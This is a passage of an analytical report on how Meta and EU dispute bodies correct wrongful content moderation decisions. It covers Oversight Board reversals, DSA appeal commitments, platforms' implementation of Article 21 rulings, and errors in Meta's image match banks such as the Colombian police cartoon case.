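The Board called this "careless enforcement" and listed earlier summary decisions about wrongful removals under the same rules. The removed content included a link to a Wikipedia article about the Syrian group Hayat Tahrir al-Sham and a post about the anti-colonial leader Amílcar Cabral. Anyone with a little background knowledge who looked at these posts could easily recognise the errors, so it is harder to blame them on the difficulty of the rules.

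The posts had not changed between Meta's decision to remove them and its reversal. The second review probably differed in who looked at the posts, how much time the reviewers had, and how much the answer mattered to the company. A case from the Board is likely to reach staff who know the subject and can check a party's history. Those staff also know that the Board may publish the result.

If expertise and time explain the reversals, Meta is probably wrong, by its own standards, to refuse many of the appeals it rejects every day. If publicity explains them, Meta may be reversing borderline decisions to avoid an argument, and its reversals would overstate the number of clear mistakes. Meta could test this by sending its specialists some of the Board's cases without telling them where the cases came from. If the specialists reversed just as many, publicity would not be the reason. The Ethiopian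 posts don't look borderline, so publicity alone is a poor explanation for that reversal.

### How far these cases can be generalised

The Oversight Board reviews a tiny selection of Meta's decisions. In 2024 it received 558,235 appeals and issued 65 decisions, about one for every 8,600 appeals. The Board counts 31 of those 65 as summary decisions. Every summary decision is a reversal by definition, so they can't be used to estimate Meta's error rate.

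Summary decisions also distort the Board's headline figures. The Board overturned Meta in 9 of 12 decisions (75%) in 2022 and, according to the Oversight Board's *2023 Annual Report* (2026), around 90% of the time in 2023. Most of this apparent decline in Meta's performance comes from summary decisions, a format that did not exist in 2022 and accounted for 29 of the 53 decisions in 2023. Without them, the Board overturned Meta in roughly 19 of 24 cases in 2023, or 79%.

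The 64% from the 2022 shortlist is better evidence because the shortlist includes cases in which Meta stood by its decision. The Oversight Board found the result concerning, but cautioned that the sample was small and that the Board deliberately looks for the most difficult cases. Even if the 50 cases had been chosen at random, the margin of error would be about 13 percentage points.

This selection could bias the figure in either direction. Difficult cases include many close calls, which a second review can easily reverse, and the committee may also be drawn to posts that seem plainly innocent. On the other hand, Meta might be more inclined to defend its position on a hard question than to defend a silly mistake. The 64% doesn't mean that Meta was wrong about 64% of the 1.3 million appeals the Board received that year.

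The rise from 39% to 64% is too large to be due to chance alone. Meta's enforcement may have got worse, the Board may have become better at spotting errors, or Meta may have become more willing to concede them. The Board's reports for 2023 and 2024 count the summary decisions but not the shortlisted cases, so they don't show whether the trend continued.

These cases are good evidence of how the process fails. A user must normally exhaust Meta's own appeals before going to the Board, so each reversal tends to show that an error Meta itself recognises got past its internal review, and the details often suggest how. A single case may also represent many others, because the same wrong instruction can affect every reviewer who uses it, and automation can repeat one bad decision many times, as it did with a cartoon of the Colombian police. But the cases alone don't show how many others there are.

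It would help with that if Meta's specialists re-reviewed a random sample of the appeals that reach the Board each year. A sample of 400 would give a margin of error of about five percentage points. The result would apply only to people persistent enough to go to the Board, but their appeals are far more numerous and less unusual than the 50 cases on a shortlist.

### The Board's first case about a closed account

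Closing an account can also cut the user off from the notice and the appeal form. The Oversight Board took up this problem in *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (June 2026). In 2025, Meta had permanently disabled an Instagram account with more than 70,000 followers that had posted two images of a journalist with a bullseye over her face. The Board agreed with the ban because the images were credible threats of violence, but it had serious concerns about how Meta reached such decisions.

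The journalist got Meta to act only because she knew people who worked there. After she first complained to them, Meta removed a post insulting her but missed the threats. After she complained again, it found the threats and disabled the account. The Board observed that a user without such connections would have had no recourse. The journalist wanted posts removed and the Urdu newspaper wanted one restored, but both needed someone with the authority to act to look carefully.

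More than 750 public comments met the Board's terms for submission. Most came from users who did not understand why Meta had disabled their accounts or who thought the reason was wrong. Many said that Meta had accused them of posting child sexual exploitation material and that they had posted nothing like it. Some found no way to appeal, and others lost their appeals within moments. Some opened new accounts to pay for Meta Verified, a subscription that includes access to support staff, but got no useful help. Meta then closed some of the new accounts because their owners were already banned.

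The comments can't show what share of bans are wrong, because people with a grievance are the most likely to comment and some of these users may have broken the rules. The comments are better evidence about the process, since even someone whom Meta was right to ban should get a reason and a chance to contest the ban. The Board described the reports of instant refusals as anecdotal, but noted that many seemed to involve violations for which Meta closes an account after a single offence.

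The Oversight Board also found Meta's published rules confusing. One page gave five strikes as the threshold at which a user may lose the ability to create content for 30 days, while another gave ten. The rules also did not list all the restrictions Meta applies to an Instagram account before closing it. Meta told the Board that it never temporarily suspends Instagram accounts for breaking the rules, and only stops them from broadcasting live. The banned account had received that penalty ten times. Many people never broadcast live, so they might not see this penalty as a warning that they could soon lose their account.

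The Board argued that an appeal review is not effective if Meta merely runs "the same decision through the same automated process". The same software with the same information will usually give the same answer, so a review needs either new information or a different kind of reviewer to reach a different one. The Board asked for both, saying that platforms should let users explain in writing why they object and should prioritize human review in borderline cases.

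SMEX, a digital rights group that had submitted a comment on the case, pointed to another Board recommendation, from October 2025, that reviewers should not hear appeals against their own decisions. That is a sensible minimum, but it would not have helped in the Taliban case, where the second reviewer was already a different person.

Meta itself had referred the case to the Board. In *Account Ban for Targeting Public Figures*, published in January 2026, the company said it found the case difficult because of the tension between safety, voice and dignity, and promised to implement the decision. Since the Board upheld the ban, Meta had nothing to reverse. The case was a pilot, so the Board made no formal recommendations, and its usual power to demand a public reply within 60 days did not apply. Engadget's *Even Meta's Oversight Board thinks its rules for banning accounts are baffling* called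 it unclear whether Meta planned any substantial policy changes.

Michael McConnell, a co-chair of the Oversight Board, credited Meta with doing more than most of its competitors. Earlier in 2026, Meta had launched an AI support assistant that makes it easier to see why Meta removed a post, how to appeal and what has happened to the appeal. The assistant could solve much of the problem with notices if its answers match the rules, but it doesn't change who decides the appeal. The Board expects to make formal recommendations in later account cases, possibly including the Romanian case that Meta referred in December 2026.

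### The European Commission's case on Meta's appeals

In October 2025, the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta did not let EU users of Facebook and Instagram challenge moderation decisions effectively (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations*, 2025). According to Slaughter and May, users apparently could not give reasons for their appeal or supply evidence. For instance, someone trying to recover a Facebook page could not attach a document to prove that it was theirs (Ströbele Romero, *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach*, 2026).

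The Irish regulator had passed on dozens of user complaints. Commission officials spoke of "hundreds of complaints" about Meta's platforms, according to heise online's *EU Commission Accuses Meta of Insufficient Complaint Reporting Systems*. After a final decision against Meta, the Commission could have fined the company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

Meta denied that it had broken the law. It said it had changed its reporting, appeal and data-access tools in the EU since the DSA came into force, and was confident that these met the requirements. The Oversight Board reported one relevant change, which was that Meta had begun to let users add context when they appealed the removal of a post for hate speech. But this applied only to the hate speech rule, and the Commission was objecting to the appeal process in general.

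The European Commission and Meta settled this part of the case without a final ruling on whether Meta had broken the law. On 30 November 2026, the Commission made a set of promises from Meta legally binding, according to its announcement, *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*. Meta has four months, until the end of March 2027, to carry them out. The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026) reports that users who appeal will get a text box to explain their complaint and will be able to attach up to three files.

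The Commission told Ströbele Romero that closing the case does not mean it has found that Meta complies with all the rules on reporting content, and that it may open new proceedings. It currently has none open on Meta's content moderation or complaint procedures. Other parts of the investigation that began in April 2024 continue. On 3 December 2026, for example, the Commission issued preliminary findings about scam advertisements (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026).

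A text box could help a lot in a case like the Ethiopian posts, where a sentence from the user could have cleared up the confusion. It would probably have helped the Urdu newspaper less. The reviewers could already see that the newspaper had linked to its own article, but their instructions did not explain what counted as reporting. The commitments also cover only users in the EU, so a newspaper in Hyderabad would not get the text box.

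Martha Dimitratou, who runs the campaign group Repro Uncensored, wants Meta to explain who will examine the new evidence and what part automation will play. She also wants the Commission to press for clear deadlines for lifting unlawful bans. Her group documented more than 700 reports across Europe in 2026, over 360 of them from EU countries. Account holders said their attempts to get redress under the DSA had largely failed.

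Her first question matters most. If software reads the text box and gives it little weight, users will have more to fill in and no better chance of winning. If the new evidence matters, Meta's EU reports for 2027 should show the share of successful appeals rising after March, unless the easier form also attracts many more hopeless appeals.

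## Whether platforms carry out rulings that go against them

In December 2025, a Czech photographer asked Appeals Centre Europe to review Facebook's removal of an artistic nude. Both nipples were blurred, in line with Meta's rules. The Centre obtained the photo from Meta, disagreed with the removal and recommended restoring it for users over 18. Meta did so in March 2026, according to Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report April 2025 to March 2026* (2026). Article 21 of the DSA is meant to correct errors in this way, but most disputes about removed posts and closed accounts don't get as far as a review of the content.

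### From a dispute to a restored post

Users of Appeals Centre Europe submit a form free of charge, and staff check whether the body covers the dispute and has enough information. About half of the 24,000 disputes it received between April 2025 and March 2026 passed this check. User Rights, the dispute body in Berlin, rejected 4,281 of the 8,749 cases it received in 2025. According to Eder and colleagues, about half of those rejections were for disputes it considered outside Article 21.

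The Centre then asks the platform for the disputed post or, if the platform suspended an account, for the last post that led to the suspension. The Centre's reviewers use this material to decide whether the platform followed its own rules. If the platform doesn't send it within 30 days, the Centre may issue a default decision for the user. When the complaint is about a harmful post that the platform left online, the reviewers can open the link themselves. They can't do that with a post the platform has removed, so users who say a platform wrongly penalised them depend most on its cooperation.

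User Rights forwards the user's explanation to the platform at the start of a case, so the platform can reverse its decision before any ruling. These reversals, called immediate remedies, ended 35.8% of completed cases in 2025. The share was more than half at one platform and only about 2% at another. The Central European Appeals Hub, a smaller body in Slovakia, recorded 16 immediate remedies in 165 concluded cases.

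Platforms decide whether to carry out rulings that go against them. Hughes (2026), in *The DSA's Sleeping Giant is Waking Up*, argues that the duty to engage in good faith requires a platform to consider each ruling and consistently tell the user and the body that issued it whether it has been implemented. Hughes runs Appeals Centre Europe, which still doesn't receive this information consistently. A dispute can therefore stall because the platform withholds the material or ignores the ruling. In other cases, the platform may have acted without anyone outside the company knowing.

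### Facebook's implementation rate

Meta reported receiving 491 rulings about Facebook in the first half of 2025, of which 196 upheld its decision and 295 reversed it. It also reported carrying out the rulings in 32% of disputes, but did not say which disputes that percentage was based on.

If the 32% is a share of the 295 rulings against Facebook, Meta carried out about 94 of them.

If the percentage is a share of all 491 rulings, Meta implemented about 157 of them. If all 157 went against Facebook, Meta implemented about 53% of the 295 adverse rulings. That is the maximum, because Meta may have counted some rulings in its favour as implemented. It can't have counted all of those, because there were 196, more than the total it implemented.

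For Instagram, Meta (2025) reported fewer rulings, a larger share of them adverse, and a lower implementation rate.

| Service | Rulings received | Rulings against Meta | Reported as implemented | Rate if the base is adverse rulings | Highest possible rate if the base is all rulings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 491 | 295 | 32% | 32% | 53% |
| Instagram | 241 | 195 | 23% | 23% | 28% |

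Even on the reading most favourable to Meta, it left nearly half of the adverse rulings about Facebook and over 70% of those about Instagram unimplemented. Meta could clarify which total these percentages should be based on by adding one number to its table.

Meta doesn't separate rulings in favor of restoring something from rulings in favor of taking something down, or default decisions from those in which a reviewer saw the post. The 32% figure therefore doesn't measure how often Meta corrected a wrongful removal after an independent reviewer had found one.

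Meta counts rulings because it says it cannot track how many disputes users submit. Its table therefore leaves out disputes that never reached a ruling, including any that Meta settled early by restoring the post. A platform that promptly fixed its obvious mistakes could have a low implementation rate, because only the contested cases would reach a ruling. Meta also reports a median of 42.5 hours to complete a dispute, but this excludes the time before it receives the ruling. Users of Appeals Centre Europe had waited 65 days on average by then.

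These rulings cover a very small part of Facebook's enforcement. In the same six months, users filed about 6.1 million appeals with Meta over removed posts and closed accounts on Facebook, or more than 12,000 for each ruling. eucrim's *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* reports that the bodies reviewed just over 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and other major platforms.

### Two measures of success at User Rights

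User Rights has a standard procedure for asking platforms whether they carried out its rulings, so its figures are more complete than most. The figures cover disputes from all 27 EU countries about TikTok, Instagram, Facebook, LinkedIn and Pinterest, according to User Rights' *Article 21 of the DSA in Practice*. The results below come from Eder and colleagues. Two of the five work for User Rights and three for Tremau, which sells moderation software and compliance advice. They therefore have some interest in presenting dispute settlement as worthwhile, but that doesn't explain the large differences between platforms.

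The first measure, from the institution's point of view, is the share of cases in which the platform ended up treating the post or account as User Rights recommended. A case counts as a success if the platform reversed itself early, if it carried out a ruling for the user, or if User Rights agreed with the platform. The share was 64.9% overall, approaching 90% at TikTok and around 13% at Meta.

The second measure is how often users got what they wanted. It counts immediate remedies and substantive rulings for the user that the platform carried out, but not cases in which User Rights sided with the platform. By this measure, users succeeded in 69% of cases at TikTok, 53% at LinkedIn and under 7% at Meta.

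Both measures include cases that never led to a ruling against the platform, so neither is an implementation rate, but the published percentages allow a rough estimate of one. The first row of the table below is User Rights' own figure. The other rows are calculated from that figure, the 64.9%, and the 84.4% of concluded proceedings in which the platform's original decision failed.

| Outcome | Share of completed cases | Success by the first measure? | Success for the user? |
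|---|---|---|---|
| Platform reversed itself before a ruling | 35.8% | Yes | Yes |
| User Rights agreed with the platform | 15.6% | Yes | No |
| Platform lost and carried out the ruling | 13.5% | Yes | Yes, if the ruling was substantive |
| Platform lost and did not carry out the ruling | 35.1% | No | No |

Platforms lost 48.6% of the cases at the ruling stage and complied in 13.5%, so they would have carried out about 28% of the rulings against them, assuming that all the percentages have the same base and that the 84.4% includes immediate remedies. If it excludes them, the rate would be about 35%. Both estimates are far below 64.9%, which results more from early reversals than from compliance with rulings.

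The first measure alone puts an upper limit of 13% on the share of rulings against Meta that it carried out. If 13% of cases ended as User Rights recommended, Meta lost the other 87% and did not comply. The true share is lower if some of the 13% were early reversals or rulings in Meta's favour.

That is much worse than the 32% Meta reported for Facebook, but the two figures cover different disputes. The Koordinierungsstelle für Digitale Dienste, Germany's DSA regulator, did not allow User Rights to take Facebook cases until 25 June 2025, according to its *Tätigkeitsbericht 2025* (2026), so nearly all of the 491 Facebook rulings from the first half of the year must have come from other bodies.

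The comparison is also harder to interpret because many of the rulings that Meta ignored may have been based on missing information. In disputes about restricted content where User Rights expected the platform to supply the post, it decided 66% of cases on that basis, nearly always for the user.

### Why a default decision does not show an error

By the end of March 2026, Appeals Centre Europe had made just over 10,200 decisions on disputes received in the previous twelve months. Of these, 72% were default decisions, made without reviewers seeing the content. The Centre's 59% overturn rate covers only the other 28%.

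The type of dispute made a large difference.

| Subject of the dispute | Eligible disputes | Decided on the content | Platform overturned, where reviewers saw the content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspended account | Over 5,000 | Fewer than 150 | 35% |
| Removed post | About 2,000 | Nearly 600 | 52% |
| Post left online | Nearly 5,000 | Over 2,100 | 63% |

People who wanted their account back were the largest group, and they almost never got a review of the evidence. Meta sent the content in fewer than 100 of the more than 4,600 account disputes about Facebook and Instagram.

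Default decisions formally count as wins for the user, so combining them with ordinary decisions would suggest that the Centre found platforms at fault 88% of the time instead of 59%. Combining them would be even more misleading for account disputes, because users formally won nearly all of them, but the platform was right in about two-thirds of those the Centre could examine.

The 35% also can't be applied to the other accounts, because the platforms determined which cases the Centre could examine. They may have found it easiest to supply evidence where the violation was clear and well documented, in which case the bans the Centre couldn't examine would be wrong more often. But many of those bans may involve fake accounts, which platforms often identify from signals other than posts, and most of these could be correct. Only a random sample of the unexamined cases would show which effect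 is larger.

The share of default decisions has grown from roughly half of all the Centre's decisions up to August 2025 to 72% in the later period, which overlaps with the first. The earlier figure is calculated from a report by RTÉ, Ireland's public broadcaster, that the Centre decided for users in more than three-quarters of its first 1,500 or so decisions, and that about two-thirds of the decisions for users were defaults. The Centre only began taking account disputes in the middle of 2025, so the change in the kind of dispute probably explains much of the increase.

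A platform can withhold evidence from a dispute body, lose by default and then ignore the decision, leaving the user with a favourable ruling but still no account. The Centre says frustrated users write to it about this every week. Deciding against a party that withholds evidence is a sensible rule in a court because the loser has to comply with the judgment.

### The platforms' reasons for withholding material

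Dawn's *YouTube, platforms not cooperating enough on EU content disputes* (2025) reported that Appeals Centre Europe had received no content from YouTube between November 2024 and August 2025, and had decided only 29 of 343 eligible disputes about the platform. In another version of the story, a YouTube spokesperson replied that the Centre had not put in place the privacy safeguards needed to share user data. The two sides have since finalised a data-sharing agreement, and YouTube has sent its first posts for review.

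To judge a comment, a reviewer may need to see its thread and the video under discussion, which can contain other people's personal data. ODS Network's *Best Practices for a functioning, user-friendly and sustainable ODS Sector* (2026), a joint paper by the dispute bodies, reports that platforms tend to share only the disputed item and are unsure whether the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, allows more. The network argues that the DSA's duty to cooperate supplies the legal basis, but the question remains open. The platforms' caution is understandable for threads, but it is a poor reason to withhold a post from a body that the post's own author has asked to review it.

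In other cases platforms tell the Centre that they can't find the content, even when the user has supplied all the information that the Centre and the platforms agreed was necessary. Sometimes they send only the account's profile text, which is of little use. The platforms may well be telling the truth. According to Eder and colleagues, some platforms struggle to trace a moderation decision through their own systems, and divided internal workflows make it hard to compile an account's history. But a platform that can't find the post behind a ban will also have trouble reviewing the ban when the user appeals.

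The most important dispute is over which decisions can be challenged. Article 21 of the DSA covers the same decisions as Article 20, which are those taken because information a user provided was illegal or against the platform's terms. Platforms argue that many account bans fall outside this scope because they punish behaviour. In one refusal letter quoted by the ODS Network, a platform said that an account had violated policies on "account integrity and authenticity", that the dispute was therefore out of scope, and that it would not engage further. The letter doesn't identify a post, a specific rule or any evidence.

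The network agrees that users can't bring a dispute when a platform has acted solely because someone ran several accounts to inflate engagement figures, tried to break into other people's accounts, distributed malware or logged in from a blocked device. It objects when platforms extend the behaviour argument to repeated violations and impersonation. A ban for repeated violations results from strikes, each given for a particular post. Impersonation usually involves a name, a picture and posts, all information that the user shared. The network says platforms have used the behaviour argument to keep thousands of cases out of the system.

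The network seems to have the better case on strikes. It would be odd if a user could contest each removal but not the ban that the removals add up to. The platforms' case is stronger on fake accounts, though a dispute body can't tell a fake account from a wrongly banned person if the platform sends only a standard letter. The outcome matters a great deal because 98% of Facebook's account closures in the first half of 2025 fell under account integrity.

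Meta's own reporting is also hard to reconcile with a broad exclusion. The network's comments imply that Meta sent the letter about account integrity. Yet Meta lists over 2.8 million appeals against account integrity closures on Facebook among the complaints in its DSA report, and it reversed more than 550,000 of those closures. Meta may simply offer more appeals than the law requires. Still, it often gets these decisions wrong or at least changes them, and users who lose the internal appeal may find that no outside body can examine the evidence.

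The dispute bodies also have a financial interest in the scope of Article 21. One of their network's stated aims is a stable financial foundation for its members. Platforms pay for the proceedings, so a broad reading brings the bodies more paid work and costs the platforms more. A ruling by a regulator or a court would therefore be more persuasive than either side's interpretation.

### What happens after the ruling

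Dispute bodies often have to find out for themselves whether a platform complied. According to the European Commission, the annual reports they must give their national regulators cover the number of disputes, the outcomes, the time taken and any difficulties. The Commission's description doesn't mention implementation, and platforms are responsible for publishing the share of decisions they implement. The Central European Appeals Hub reports difficulty tracking what platforms do after a decision.

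Appeals Centre Europe publishes no overall implementation rate, but it describes some outcomes. In one case, TikTok had suspended a Romanian user's account for hate speech. The Centre found that the post did not degrade anyone from a protected group and recommended restoring the post and removing the strike. TikTok reported that it had done both, a rare public example of a platform confirming that it had corrected a penalty as well as a removal.

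The outcomes were much worse when civil society groups complained about posts that platforms had left online. The Centre reviewed the content in over 1,000 such disputes, brought by three groups from Slovakia, Poland and Belgium, and found against the platform in 68%. It knows of only a handful of these roughly 700 rulings that platforms carried out. In the other cases, the platforms rejected the decision or did not respond. These rulings concern posts wrongly left online, so they don't show how platforms treat people they have wrongly penalised. But missing evidence can't explain why platforms carried out so few, because the reviewers had seen every post.

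*Rights without reach* describes 50 proceedings that HateAid, a German organisation that supports people facing abuse online, started at four dispute bodies between October 2024 and July 2025 to test the system. All 50 were about posts that HateAid's lawyers considered illegal and that platforms had not removed.

In half of the cases, the body had not decided after at least 90 days, the normal legal limit. The Maltese body ADROIT had not decided any of its 11 cases, and the Austrian body RTR had decided only one of 14. Platforms may be partly to blame for such delays. RTR reported that a complex procedure for connecting to the platforms had hindered cooperation in about 44% of admissible cases. It had received 1,004 applications by the end of 2025, according to its *Jahresbericht 2025 aussergerichtliche Streitbeilegungsstelle*.

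The bodies decided the other 25 cases. In 20 of them, they confirmed that the post was illegal and asked the platform to take it down. Platforms did so about 65% of the time. They repeatedly failed to tell anyone when they removed a post, so HateAid had to check the posts by hand, and it couldn't always tell whether a post had disappeared because of the ruling.

The 65% rate is surprisingly high compared with the other evidence, but it is based on only 20 rulings, so each one changes it by five percentage points. HateAid calls its results unrepresentative. Its lawyers had selected clear cases, and nearly all of the decisions came from User Rights, mostly before it covered Facebook. The posts were also allegedly illegal, and platforms can become liable for illegal content if they fail to act after a notice, whereas they have no comparable legal reason to restore a harmless post.

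HateAid also found a discrepancy in X's own reporting. X reported receiving no proceedings from dispute bodies between October 2024 and March 2025, but HateAid had brought two against it in that period, and ADROIT said it had forwarded one of them to X before the period ended. Either ADROIT or X may have lost the case, but an outsider can't tell without a shared case number in both sets of records.

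### What the best-practice talks have produced

In 2025, national regulators set up an initiative on best practices for dispute settlement. It brings platforms, dispute bodies, regulators and the European Commission together for talks. The Koordinierungsstelle für Digitale Dienste expected the substantive work to begin in 2026.

By May 2026 they had drafted a table of the material a platform should send for each type of case, but had not settled the main disputes. The dispute bodies were discussing the draft with the Digital Trust & Safety Partnership, an industry association. For a removed post, for example, the bodies want the original post with its caption and description. The material in the table is meant to be enough in at least 80% of cases. The two sides agree that a body may ask for more information when it needs it, but they have not agreed on how much platforms have to share.

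The ODS Network reported that its members had discussed the most urgent problems at length with platforms or regulators but had found no solution. It asked the regulators to confirm that a ban based on posts is within scope, that a platform must give specific evidence when it claims otherwise, and that data protection law allows platforms to share the surrounding content. In June 2026 Hughes wrote that a solution for account suspensions was still in progress and that "time is pressing".

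An agreement like this could greatly reduce the number of default decisions, so more users would learn whether an independent reviewer thought the platform was wrong. The rulings would still not be binding. Appeals Centre Europe is separately pressing platforms to report whether they have carried out each decision, so that it can tell the user.

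## Correcting every case that shares the same mistake

A platform that carried out every outside ruling would still correct only the decisions that somebody had disputed. Wrong decisions often come in groups, because one bad entry in a match bank, one badly trained classifier or one gap in the reviewers' instructions can produce thousands of them. Software can search for copies of the same image, so those are the easiest to find. Posts that share only the reason they were misjudged are much harder to find.

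### How a match bank repeats a decision

Meta calls its match banks Media Matching Service banks, and the Oversight Board's *Colombian police cartoon* (2022) describes how they work. A reviewer checking ordinary posts finds an image that seems to break a rule and proposes it for a bank. For banks under the rules on dangerous organisations, two reviewers must agree to add the image. Software then converts the image into a hash, a string of data used to identify it, and stores the hash in a bank for a particular rule or part of a rule.

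From then on, the software compares the hashes of other images with the ones in the bank. When it finds a match, it takes the action engineers have set for that bank. It may delete the post, cover it with a warning screen, or, if the bank holds images that reviewers have cleared, leave it alone. The software checks new uploads and, for some banks, also searches posts that have been on the platform for years.

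A successful appeal restores one post, but the hash stays in the bank. When the next person uploads the same image, the software removes it again, and that person has to appeal too. To stop this, someone has to delete the hash or move it to a bank of cleared images. Meta then has to find the other posts the software removed because of that hash, restore them and lift the strikes. This should be fairly easy if the software logs which hash caused each removal.

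### The Colombian police cartoon

In September 2020, during widespread protests in Colombia after a police killing, a Facebook user posted a cartoon as a comment on someone else's post. It imitated the national police crest but showed three officers with batons beating a person on the ground. In January 2022, Meta's software removed the cartoon because it matched an image that a reviewer had mistakenly put in an image bank for criminal organisations. By then the comment had been viewed three times, and nobody had reported it.

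It isn't clear how the cartoon got past the requirement that two reviewers agree. Both may have made the same mistake, or the check may have failed in some other way.

The user appealed and lost. The reviewer decided that the cartoon broke the rule on violence and incitement instead of the one on dangerous organisations. Meta later admitted that both decisions were wrong.

Most other people who appealed removals of the cartoon succeeded. Users won 210 of 215 appeals, or 98%. Each time, a reviewer looked at the drawing and found that it broke no rule. Meta has said that one person's appeal can be enough to restore every copy of something it wrongly removed, but the cartoon's entry stayed in the bank despite the 210 successful appeals.

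One of Meta's systems looks for items in a bank that attract many successful appeals, and it was running on this bank. It alerted the engineering team at around the time Meta removed the user's comment, but nobody had reviewed the entry by the time the Oversight Board raised the case a month later. The Board could not establish whether the engineers had told the people responsible for re-reviewing it. The correction probably stalled between the two teams.

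After the Board selected the case, Meta restored the comment, reversed all the remaining removals and lifted the strikes and feature limits that came with them. This correction was unusually thorough, but it depended on luck. The 210 people who won their appeals had nothing left to take to the Board, and this user could go there only because a reviewer had wrongly rejected the appeal. If Meta's reviewers had decided all 215 appeals correctly, the entry might have stayed in the bank for much longer.

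The number of posts the entry removed is still secret. Meta verified the count through a long process, then barred the Board from publishing it because the number might not accurately reflect the quality of the matching system. The Board said only that the number was significant, even for a company of Meta's size. The 215 appeals would mean about 2,300 removals if people appealed as often as Facebook's EU users did in early 2025, or 21,500 if only 1% appealed. The lower appeal rate is quite plausible, since few people would notice the loss of a comment from 16 months ago.

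The Board made three recommendations:

1. Meta should reassess items in its banks that have high rates of appeal and of successful appeal. It should tell the Board which rates trigger a review, and confirm publicly that this happens for every bank of violating content.
2. Meta should limit the time between flagging an item for review and removing it from the bank if it breaks no rule. It should give the Board its target and a year of data on its progress.
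3. Meta should publish error rates for mistaken entries, separately for each policy.

The second recommendation best addresses what went wrong with the cartoon. The alert had already gone off, so a more sensitive alert would have helped little without a deadline for someone to respond.

### How soon appeals should trigger a review

A few successful appeals should be enough to raise serious doubts about an entry. Suppose appeals succeed 98% of the time when the entry is wrong, as they did for the cartoon, and 10% of the time when it is right. One successful appeal is then 9.8 times as likely when the entry is wrong as when it is right. If the appeals are independent, these ratios multiply, so five successes in a row are about 90,000 (9.8⁵) times as likely when the entry is wrong. A failed appeal is even stronger evidence that the entry is right, because it is 45 times as likely in that case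 (90% against 2%).

The chance that the entry is wrong also depends on how common wrong entries are. The last column of the table assumes that one entry in 1,000 is wrong.

| Results so far | Strength of the evidence for "wrong" | Chance that the entry is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 success | 9.8 to 1 | 1% |
| 3 successes | 941 to 1 | 49% |
| 5 successes | 90,392 to 1 | 99% |
| 5 successes, 1 failure | 2,009 to 1 | 67% |

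On these assumptions, Meta could have been nearly certain about the cartoon after five appeals, and it received 215. Even three successes would have justified another look, because checking one image takes a reviewer very little time. False alarms would be rare. If a million correct entries each received at least three appeals, the first three would all succeed for about 1,000 of them. Waiting for five successes would cut that to about ten. A sensible rule would allow for an occasional failed appeal, since reviewers sometimes reject valid ones.

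Applying the same formula to all 215 appeals gives odds with 200 digits. No real evidence is that strong, so at least one of the assumptions must be wrong.

The weakest assumption is that appeals are independent. Reviewers use the same instructions, and a confusing instruction can mislead all of them. Suppose that for 1% of correct entries, a shared misunderstanding leads reviewers to grant every appeal. Five successful appeals in a row would then be only about 90 times as likely if the entry is wrong as if it is correct, and the chance that it is wrong would be 8% rather than 99%. Further appeals would hardly help, because the next reviewer would have the same misunderstanding. An 8% chance still justifies having a specialist check the image, but not deleting the entry automatically.

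Shared errors can also hide a wrong entry in a bank. If reviewers all misjudge an image, as two did with the Urdu newspaper's post on the Taliban, most appeals against it will fail and the entry will look correct. The mistake about the cartoon was easier to spot because almost everyone who reviewed it on appeal could see that it broke no rule.

Using AI to review appeals could make this problem worse. *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026) reported that AI did half of Meta's content review by June 2026 and that the share would grow. *Meta’s AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) reported that people who appeal a wrongful ban often get only another AI review.

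Meta says its newer AI systems made 13% fewer mistakes than humans on average in its latest tests, but employees say wrongly penalised users now find it harder to get a mistake fixed (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*). Both claims could be true. If one model decides every appeal about an image, it will probably give the same answer each time, so five matching decisions may provide little more evidence than one. A platform that relies on one model could lower its average error rate and still become worse at noticing the errors that remain.

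The people who appeal are not a random sample either. Supporters of a terrorist group post its logo as praise, while journalists post it in news reports. If mainly journalists appeal, they may win often even though most of the removals were right. Suppose half of the appeals against the logo's entry succeed. Five straight successes would then favour "wrong" by only 29 to 1, but they would also show that the bank is removing legitimate news. The best response might be to keep the logo in the bank and have the software send matches to a reviewer instead of deleting them.

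Counting only wins and losses also discards useful information. The user in the cartoon case lost, but the reviewer chose a different rule from the one behind the bank entry. Meta would record a failed appeal, although the reviewer in effect disagreed with the entry. An alarm would work better if it tracked whether reviewers confirmed the original reason for putting the image in the bank.

### What Meta has changed

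Meta accepted the first two recommendations in part and rejected the third. Meta's *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon* explains that no single team runs all the banks, so Meta could not apply one solution to all of them. For some established banks, teams already identified items with high appeal rates within 48 hours. Meta expected more teams to adopt an "appeals circuit breaker", which stops enforcement on a group of matching posts after a small number of successful appeals, if a large enough share of appeals succeed. Reviewers then check the content again. The circuit breaker is close to the rule in the worked example, but Meta did not publish its thresholds.

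By the second half of 2025, Meta had also finished its guidance on sudden increases in matches. According to Meta, when its system detects a high volume of matches for an item, it pauses enforcement so that someone can review the item. If the item breaks no rule, Meta removes it from the bank. If nobody finishes the review within the target time, Meta permanently suspends enforcement against the item.

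The last part is the most important change. In 2022, the cartoon stayed in the bank because the engineers delayed, and people kept losing posts. Under the new guidance, once the system has detected the spike, Meta stops removing the image if the review is late.

This should catch popular images that many people post at once, such as a cartoon during a protest. It would probably have caught the Colombian cartoon, particularly if the bank was searching years of old posts, but we can't be sure without knowing the number of removals or Meta's threshold.

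The new process could easily miss errors that accumulate slowly. An entry that wrongly removes 20 posts a week will never cause a spike, but it will remove more than 3,000 in three years. The circuit breaker could catch it if enough people appeal and win. But if users appeal only one in 100 removals, then even if every appeal succeeded, reaching five would take about 25 weeks. Meta's description of the spike system doesn't mention the circuit breaker, so it isn't clear how many banks now use both.

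A random audit of the entries themselves would cover this gap if it included some entries with few matches, which a volume-based alarm never flags.

Suspending enforcement can also let harmful content spread. Supporters of a terrorist attack may post a video of it thousands of times within hours, a surge much like that of a wrongly banked cartoon going viral. If the reviewers are late, the software will stop removing the video. Meta may have exceptions for banks of terrorist videos, and it would be surprising if it had none for child abuse images, but its public summary doesn't mention any.

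The summary also doesn't explain what happens to posts that Meta removed before the pause. Taking an item out of the bank protects people who post it later, but people who already lost a post get it back only if Meta restores it.

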